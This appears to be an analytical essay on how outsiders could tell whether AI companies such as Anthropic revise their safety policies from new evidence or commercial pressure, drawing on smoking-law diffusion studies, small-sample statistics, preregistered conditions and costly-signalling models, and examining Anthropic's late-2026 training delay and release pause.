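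| Risk information stays the same | Learning: no revision. Pressure: a revision that follows the cost | Learning: no revision. Pressure: no revision |

An outsider also needs the quiet periods in the bottom right cell for comparison, because companies also revise their policies for other reasons, such as legal advice. Suppose a company loosens a rule after 2 of 10 quiet periods, 3 of 10 events that brought only evidence of lower risk, and 7 of 10 events that raised only the cost of caution. Compared with the quiet periods, evidence of lower risk raised the rate of loosening by 10 percentage points, and the higher cost of caution raised it by 50.

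The event must also be large enough to change the company's decision. If a requirement is worth 10 to a company and costs 8, an event that raises the cost to 9 won't change the policy, even if the company cares only about money. So if a company doesn't revise its policy after a small event, that is only weak evidence about what drives its policy.

Even an event that changes only the risk information or only the commercial stakes can set off a revision that has both causes. For example, a price war in autumn might lead a company to drop a requirement that it would have kept if its staff had not learned in spring that the requirement was less useful than they thought.

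### Stakes without information

A rival's price cut is a better test if the rival's costs stay the same and it accepts a smaller profit. Such a cut takes customers away without making anyone's model more dangerous. If the rival instead cut its price because it found a cheaper way to run its models, that would make attacks cheaper too.

Threatened contracts are also hard to interpret. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 put revenue at risk and gave no new information about the danger of its models, but version 3.0 of the company's safety policy came out the same day, after about a year of work.

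Funding rounds are harder still to interpret. Investors may offer more money because they have seen a stronger model, which may also pose more risk. Safety news can change the terms of a deal too. And new money could either slow a company down or speed it up, since cash makes a delay easier to afford but new shareholders may expect faster growth. Someone who chooses between these effects after seeing the revision can attribute any outcome to commercial pressure, so the prediction has to be made beforehand.

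Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was in effect a very large funding round. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that the company would pause the general release of its new advanced models. Eadicicco reports that the pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures kept up with the pace of development. It tightened the company's practice, although the record contains no new version of its policy since July.

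Commercial pressure predicts a pause if the cash made delay cheaper, but no pause if the new shareholders made delay more expensive. The risk information had also changed, because METR's reviews and Anthropic's declaration about its threshold for automated research had come out earlier that month. The pause is therefore compatible with both learning and a commercial motive. A company concerned about its share price might prefer to announce a pause after the sale, though hiding a settled plan from investors would have been legally risky.

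### Information without stakes

A finding that a retired model was dangerous doesn't directly threaten revenue, because the company no longer sells the model. The biological laboratory trial published in February 2026 comes close to this case, since it tested models from mid-2025. But such a finding gives the company little reason to change its rules unless it also applies to current models, and the more it does, the more it affects the business, because customers and regulators will care if a current model probably shares the danger.

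Flaws in the policy's own wording come closer to the ideal. In April 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.1 in response to readers' comments on version 3.0. Anthropic explained that the doubling that defines the threshold for automated research could refer to either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and it specified the first meaning.

So new information arrived, nothing obvious happened in the market, and a revision soon followed, as the learning explanation predicts. But the choice between the two meanings affected how soon a model would cross the threshold and trigger the duties attached to it. Researchers also need computing power, so doubling their productivity may not double the rate of progress. If that rate grew with the square root of productivity, it would rise by a factor of only about 1.4. A model would then cross the threshold much sooner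 under the meaning that Anthropic rejected.

Anthropic said on its policy page that the clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy. It repeated this in the policy's changelog but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to reflect what the company had meant. The readers' comments can explain why Anthropic clarified the passage in April, but not why it chose the meaning that was harder to meet. That may well have been what it originally intended.

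Discovering a flaw in a safeguard may also change only the risk information. On 14 August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters. The learning explanation might predict that Anthropic would then tighten its policy, such as by adding a rule on how often to check the filters. But when Zinner looked at Anthropic's policy page about 90 days later, the latest dated entry was still the August report.

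This is only slight evidence against learning. The policy already called for strong filters, so Anthropic could fix the gap without changing the text. A better test would be evidence that the filters had worked as intended and still failed to prevent harm, which would show a fault in the rule itself. The gap also had commercial consequences, since customers and regulators could read about it, and by late October the company was describing its safety practices to investors as well.

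Of the three dated cases, only the readers' comments led to a new version of the policy, and they came closest to changing only the information. This case only weakly supports the learning explanation, because a company loses very little by fixing an unclear sentence. A more demanding test would be a revision that made a model harder to sell, in response to evidence that customers, investors and regulators had ignored.

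Anthropic's next policy revision may not be a better test. Zinner notes that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met its threshold for automated research. If the company rewrites the policy as a result, the revision will follow both new evidence about the speed of its research and the largest change in its finances so far.

### How a study of smoking laws separated learning from competition

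Political scientists face a similar problem when one government copies another's policy. A city that bans smoking in restaurants after its neighbours do may have learned that bans work. It may also have waited for its neighbours to act because it feared losing diners to them.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate these explanations by measuring each one differently. They studied the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000, and three kinds of law: limits on smoking in government buildings, on smoking in restaurants, and on young people's access to tobacco. For each city, year and kind of law, they recorded whether the city adopted its first such law. Their main analysis has 32,810 of these observations, of which about 1.5%, or roughly 500, were adoptions.

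Their method relies on distance, because a city can learn from a law on the other side of the state, but its diners probably won't drive that far to eat where they can smoke. The researchers therefore measured the opportunity to learn by the share of the state's population living in cities with the law. To measure competition, they added up the populations of cities within 10 miles that lacked the law and divided the total by the city's own population. If neither had a law, a town next to a city five times its size would score 5, and the city would score 0.2.

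They also measured imitation by checking whether the nearest larger city had the law. For coercion by the state government, they checked whether the state had its own law and whether it barred cities from passing theirs. The table shows how each factor changed the odds that a city would adopt a law. The last column, converted here from the study's coefficients, gives each factor's effect when the analysis included all of them.

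| Factor | Change measured | Effect on its own | Effect with the others included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 percentage points more of the state's population covered | +49% | +38% |
| Competition | One standard deviation more people nearby without the law | −33% | −26% |
| Imitation | Nearest larger city has the law | About three times the odds | +58% |
| Coercion | State has its own law | −26% | −29% |
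| Coercion | State bars local laws | −94% | −94% |

Much of what had looked like imitation was therefore learning. All the factors still had an effect, so the cities were both learning and competing.

When the researchers used measures from two years earlier, the effect of imitation fell by almost half, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities responded more to experience elsewhere. Each extra percentage point of the state's population covered by a law raised the odds of adoption by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000. The effect of competition from an equally large neighbour disappeared at a population of about 147,000.

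### What later researchers criticised

The measure of learning counts how many people live under a law, whether or not the law works, so it doesn't show that anyone learned anything. Shipan and Volden acknowledged this and called the measure an "opportunity to learn". They defended it by noting that cities rarely repealed these laws and that later health studies found them effective. They warned that the approach would work less well for policies without such evidence.

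Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, raised this objection against much of the field. They reviewed 114 articles and argued that a valid measure of learning must include whether the policy succeeded elsewhere. Of the 47 times the articles used a common indicator to measure learning, only 18 involved success. The articles also used the number of earlier adopters as evidence of learning four times, of emulation seven times and of competition once. They call this observational equivalence and recommend measuring one mechanism well rather than several badly.

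The cities might also have acted independently. If many of them noticed the harm from smoking at about the same time, their laws would cluster even without any city paying attention to another. Shipan and Volden reduced this problem by controlling for the year and local conditions such as education, income and the share of smokers in the state. But *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008), which Volden wrote with two other colleagues, showed with a mathematical model that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could arise from governments acting on their own. Gilardi (2010) wrote that learning had been "a particularly elusive hypothesis".

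A computer simulation supports this criticism. In *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, Adam (2016) modelled 49 imaginary states that repeatedly chose between two policies, one of which worked better. In one version the states learned only from their own experience, and in the other they learned mainly from their neighbours'. Adam found that researchers who rely on clusters of similar policies can wrongly conclude that states influence one another. Policy reversals were a better sign of that influence, as long as the government had stayed the same.

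### What carries over to AI companies

The most useful idea to borrow is to look for evidence that can reach a company without affecting its customers. Cities can get such evidence from other cities that are too far away to compete with them, but AI companies sell over the internet to many of the same customers, so hardly any developer is too far away to be a competitor.

Comparing a company's rules for different kinds of risk might help separate learning from commercial pressure. A price war over coding tools raises the cost of safeguards that slow down coding models, but should hardly affect filters for dangerous biology. If a company then loosened its cybersecurity rules and left its biology rules alone, with no new evidence about either, commercial pressure would be the better explanation. If it changed both sets of rules, or neither, after an equally large loss of coding revenue, it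 would be harder to blame the price war. The comparison benefits from having the same leaders, lawyers and board behind both sets of rules. It is imperfect because a company short of money may cut costs everywhere.

The measure of learning applies less well to AI. Researchers could eventually check whether smoking laws improved people's health, but an AI safeguard against a rare catastrophe may look the same whether it prevented one or was never needed. The number of companies that have adopted a safeguard is therefore weak evidence of whether it works. A better measure would track specific findings, such as a test showing that attackers can get past a filter, and record which companies had access to each finding and when.

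Adam's suggestion about reversals could help once the record is longer. If a company dropped a rule and then restored it under the same leaders, after evidence of danger and with no change in its market, that would be good evidence of learning. The changelog in Anthropic's policy doesn't yet list any rule that the company deleted and later restored.

### How many events a test would need

Suppose researchers found eight pure events of each kind, which is optimistic. Each information event suggests that the risk is lower, and each stakes event makes caution more expensive. Companies loosen a rule after 4 of the 8 information events and 6 of the 8 stakes events, which looks like evidence that commercial pressure matters more.

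Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often a difference at least this unlikely would arise if the kind of event made no difference. There are 8,008 ways to distribute ten loosenings among sixteen events. In 3,136 of them, or 39%, each kind of event gets five. Every other split is at least as uneven as the one observed, so the p-value is about 0.61, which is unremarkable. With six loosenings after stakes events, the p-value would fall below the usual limit of 0.05 only if there were at most one after information events.

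The real rates could still be 50% and 75%, which would be an important difference. But with eight events of each kind, the test would detect that difference less than one time in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 65 events of each kind.

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had two pure events of each kind a year, collecting enough would take almost 11 years. Including all twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025 would cut this to under three years, but many of them have rarely revised their policies or tell outsiders little about why they did. Shipan and Volden, by comparison, had about 500 adoptions to study.

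Even in a small sample, a single revision could be strong evidence of learning at one company if it followed clear evidence of danger, made a product harder to sell, and came without outside demands for the change. It would not show how often companies behave this way.

### Copying, delays and rejected revisions

The calculation assumes that each company decides independently, but companies read one another's policies. Suppose three of them react to the same event and their decisions have a correlation of 0.5. They then count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent companies, so researchers would need twice as many events. Copying can also put a revision in the wrong cell of the table. If one company loosens a rule because of new evidence and another follows a month later to keep up, the second revision may be mistaken for a response to the evidence.

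Delays make it hard to tell which revisions an event led to. Commercial pressure may build for months before a company gives in, and a listing can influence decisions long before the first share is sold, because it is expected. A short window would miss these effects, but a long one would catch unrelated revisions. Between October 2024 and July 2026, Anthropic never went more than 286 days without publishing a new version, so with a ten-month window, every event in that period would appear to have led to a revision. From late February 2026, the longest gap was 43 days, so a window of just over six weeks would have had the same result.

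Outsiders also don't see the revisions that a company considered and rejected. Anthropic promises to publish each new version and record what changed, but it doesn't promise to publish proposals that its leaders or board turn down. Two companies could each go through eight commercial setbacks and loosen a rule after two of them. At the first, managers might have asked for a looser rule all eight times, with the board refusing six. At the second, managers might have asked only twice, with the board agreeing both times. Both companies would have the same public record, even though only the first board resisted pressure.

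Decisions not to tighten a policy are just as important. After bad news about a safeguard, one company's researchers might study the evidence and conclude that the existing rule is strong enough. At another company, researchers might propose a stricter rule and be overruled because it would delay a launch. The public sees no revision in either case, even though only the second company decided for commercial reasons.

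## Rules for revision set in advance, and restraint that costs money

A company that wants outsiders to believe its reasons can make its next revision easier to interpret by saying beforehand what would lead it to change a rule, or by holding back when that costs it money.

### Choosing the test before seeing the result

Drug trials have a similar problem. Suppose a trial measures twenty independent outcomes, such as pain, blood pressure and nights in hospital, and the drug does nothing. There is still a 64% chance that at least one outcome will look significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the researchers can choose afterwards which outcome to report, a reported success is at most about 1.6 times as likely with a drug that works as with one that doesn't (1 / 0.64).

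Researchers register a trial's main outcome before they have any results. A useless drug then succeeds only 5% of the time, so if a good drug succeeds 80% of the time, it is 16 times as likely to succeed. The researchers can still report a different outcome, but readers can see that they switched.

An AI company that revises its safety policy chooses its reason afterwards, from a year's worth of test results, complaints and news. That is why, in the earlier example, an announcement full of lessons learned barely changed either reader's mind.

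Suppose instead that a company announces in January that it will test every six months instead of every three if the next four rounds find no problem that six-monthly testing would have caught too late. In the autumn, a rival's launch makes testing more expensive. A company that is learning loosens the rule 90% of the time if the condition is met, and 5% of the time if it isn't, because it may have learned something it didn't foresee. A company under commercial pressure loosens it 60% of the time either way. The last two columns show how sure the trusting reader, who began at 80%, and the distrustful reader, who began at 20%, now are that the company was learning.

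| What happens | If learning | If under pressure | Likelihood ratio | Trusting reader | Distrustful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition met, rule loosened | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% | 27% |
| Condition not met, rule kept | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 90% | 37% |
| Condition not met, rule loosened | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 25% | 2% |

A company gains a little trust each time it follows a condition it set in advance for revising its safety policy, and loses a lot if it doesn't. This works only if the company doesn't know the result when it writes the condition, and if somebody else can check whether the condition was met. Otherwise a company under pressure would write a condition it was sure to meet.

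A company can also say what would make it reverse a change. If it drops a promise to pause and says it will restore the promise once a law binds its competitors, it has admitted that competition was the deciding factor. If it says instead that a particular test result would make it reverse the change, outsiders can hold it to that if the result occurs.

### What the frameworks already contain

Most of the existing rules cover who can change a policy and what the company has to publish. Anthropic's board must approve each revision, but the approval rule doesn't specify what evidence should justify one. California's SB 53 requires a justification, but only after the change. On its policy page, Anthropic says it expects to make further changes as it learns how the policy works in practice, and that it will log them all, but it doesn't say which findings would lead to which revisions. Version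 2.1 similarly commits the company to reconsidering the capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, without specifying what would justify changing them.

One of Anthropic's statements comes close to setting a rule for revision in advance. In October 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area did not allow for a sixfold increase in scale, and said that numerical predictions "may become necessary" if abilities stopped improving smoothly. An outsider could therefore ask for those predictions if a model's abilities jumped unexpectedly, although Anthropic did not say how big a jump would count.

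The other statement came with the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, when Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Because the promise came first, nobody could say Anthropic had invented the requirement to suit that month's news. But keeping the promise was a fairly easy test, because a report costs much less than a new safeguard.

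Companies also publish competitor clauses in advance, but these don't help much in telling learning from commercial pressure, because a rival's launch changes both the risk a release would add and the money a company loses by waiting. A condition set in advance separates the two only if it concerns just one of them.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a larger role in checking evidence. The Trust has a say over outside reviews of risk reports and receives regular briefings from the company. Many clinical trials have a comparable body, a committee of independent experts who review the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it under rules written at the start. The Trust has some of that committee's access but no such rules to apply. Its new powers also concern risk reports rather than policy revisions, on which the board only has to consult the Trust.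 If Anthropic published conditions for revising its policy, reviewers approved by the Trust could confirm whether the company had met them, even when the evidence was too sensitive to publish.

### Whether advance conditions bind a company to the wrong thing

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, provided the company predicted the future well. Otherwise the commitment can get in the way of doing the right thing, and staff may end up satisfying the letter of a requirement that no longer makes sense. He also says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable. If outsiders demand promises that can never be loosened, companies may therefore promise less.

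The original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped METR develop in 2023, shows how a condition set in advance can fail. Under the proposal, a developer might continue despite the danger if other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks tests reveal danger less clearly than the proposal assumed. A condition that depends on clear evidence of danger gives no guidance while the evidence is as ambiguous as Anthropic found it in biology.

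I think this objection mostly doesn't apply to conditions for *revision*, because they require a company to explain what it does, not to take a particular action. A company that finds it chose a bad condition can ignore it and say why, just as researchers can report an outcome they did not register as long as they label it. A company can also set conditions for unclear evidence, such as what it will do if a trial is still inconclusive after a year. Karnofsky himself wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", which requires that somebody can tell the good reasons from the bad.

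The objection is still partly right, because the more surprises there are, the more often an honest company will have to depart from its conditions. Suppose a learning company loosened the rule 30% of the time with the condition unmet, instead of 5%. A company under pressure would then be only twice as likely to do so, not twelve times, and the trusting reader's confidence that the company was learning would drop from 80% to 67%, not to 25%. Advance conditions are therefore most useful for narrow rules that a company has some experience with, such as how often to test, and least useful for models that are still two years away.

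### When restraint is informative

A company can also reveal what moves it by giving something up. The economist Michael Spence analysed such signals in 1973, using the example of job applicants who show their ability by getting an education that less able applicants would find too costly. For a company's restraint to separate the two explanations, it must satisfy

benefit to a company moved by evidence > cost > benefit to a company moved by commerce

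Suppose one company is moved by evidence and another by commerce, and delaying a training run would cost either of them 10. Either would gain goodwill worth 4 from customers, staff and regulators. The company moved by evidence also values the reduction in danger at 8, so its total benefit is 12 and it delays. The company moved by commerce puts no value on that reduction, so its benefit is only 4 and it doesn't delay. A delay therefore shows that a company is moved by evidence. The table uses other values for the cost and the goodwill.

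| Goodwill | Cost | Company moved by evidence | Company moved by commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | Delays | Carries on |
| 4 | 3 | Delays | Delays |
| 4 | 15 | Carries on | Carries on |
| 11 | 10 | Delays | Delays |

With goodwill worth 4, the delay is informative only if it costs between 4 and 12. If it costs less, any company would delay. If it costs more, even the careful company won't, so a critic can't conclude much from a company's refusal to accept a very expensive delay. In the last row the delay costs as much as in the first, but the goodwill is worth enough to cover it.

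### What Anthropic held back in November 2026

Amodei announced several kinds of restraint in his essay of 30 November, and some news reports treated them as one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage on releases, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the waiting period.

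| Measure | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Until the filters against misuse improve | The filters fell short of what more capable models need |
| Keep new frontier models out of research on improving capabilities | 14 days after training, as an experiment | A first step towards a limit on AI that improves itself |

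*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

The release pause is more plausibly learning, because Amodei attributed it to a specific finding about the filters. Outsiders can later ask whether the filters improved before releases resumed. For the pretraining delay, Amodei said there had been no incident or credible concern about one, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Anthropic therefore had no recent scandal to respond to, unlike OpenAI when it paused training after its July incident. But without an incident, it is also less clear what new evidence prompted the delay. One possibility is METR's review of Anthropic's research speed, published earlier that month.

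The company did have critics. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared the company was not a safe AI lab. Some of the pressure came from inside. VandeHei and Allen (2026) say in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

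### How much the delay cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

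The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, the group's median estimates are that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The ranges around both estimates are very wide.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures lost progress, not lost sales. A company can lose customers because a product comes out six weeks late even if its research is on schedule. The estimate therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the delay cost little, which would put it in the second row of the table, where either kind of company would do it. The estimate also doesn't measure the main benefit Amodei claimed, which was improving security before there were any new weights to steal. That could be worthwhile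 even if the delay didn't slow progress at all.

The cost could also have been close to zero. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public statement would give someone inside the company a strong reason to expose a fake pause. This doubt applies less to the release pause, which holds back models that Anthropic could otherwise start selling.

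### Why restraint may pay

Amodei argues for restraint partly on the grounds that it benefits the company. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he calls these effects "very strong". If he is right, Anthropic's example may well improve the whole industry, but its restraint is also weaker evidence about its motives, because the goodwill offsets more of the cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits name a practice partly to fit in, in which case companies may overestimate how much goodwill it brings.

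Anthropic's shares closed 15.86% higher on the day of the essay, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If the announcement caused that rise, the delays more than paid for themselves, and a company with only commercial motives would have delayed too.

But the share price is confounded too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) records that the shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) cites greater trust in the company as a reason for the later rise, but also bargain hunting after the price had fallen below the offering price. News that Anthropic's models had found a weakness in new encryption methods came out on the same day. The stock had also traded on only six days before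 the essay, too few to show how much it normally moved in a day.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei published the delays together with a plan for legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason, which is that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If complying cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 40% at one that earns $50 million. On this view the delays are an investment, because they make Anthropic a more credible advocate of rules that would hurt its smaller competitors.

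Some details of the plan don't fit this charge well. Amodei's proposals target frontier models and the companies that build them, so the burden on small firms depends on how the law defines "frontier". He also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

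*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the two companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. This suggests testing whether a company's restraint depends on new rules for its rivals, because restraint that doesn't is harder to explain as a bargaining chip. The November delays partly pass this test, since Anthropic began them without any such law. But Anthropic wants the law to impose a wait four to six times as long as the one it is trying itself. A careful company might do this because it could sustain a long wait only if its rivals waited too, but so might a company that wanted credit for restraint without giving up much.

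### What further facts would show

A company gets most of the goodwill from a delay when it announces it, but pays for every week the delay lasts. Suppose the first six weeks cost 3 and the announcement brings goodwill worth 4, so a company would delay whether or not it valued the extra security work. By January a rival has launched a new model, and another six weeks would cost 6 and bring only 1 more in goodwill. A company moved by commerce would now restart training, while one that values six more weeks of security work at 8 would keep waiting.

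An extension would therefore be much more informative than the original announcement, especially if few people were paying attention by then. Amodei has said that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. But if it restarts on time, outsiders won't know whether the security was good enough or the company was no longer willing to wait. Anthropic could avoid this by publishing the standard it has to meet before it knows whether it will meet it. The framework on the pace of development that it plans to publish by 15 January would be an obvious place for that standard, provided that it comes out before the company decides.

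A training schedule from October with a November start date and computing power set aside for the run would also show that the delay was real. Anthropic might not want to publish the schedule, but its embedded evaluators, from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, could confirm the dates without revealing anything else.

It would also help to know when Anthropic decided on each measure. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had "recently" paused releases and delayed training. If it had been holding back a finished model for weeks by then, it had been paying for restraint the public didn't know about and so could not reward.
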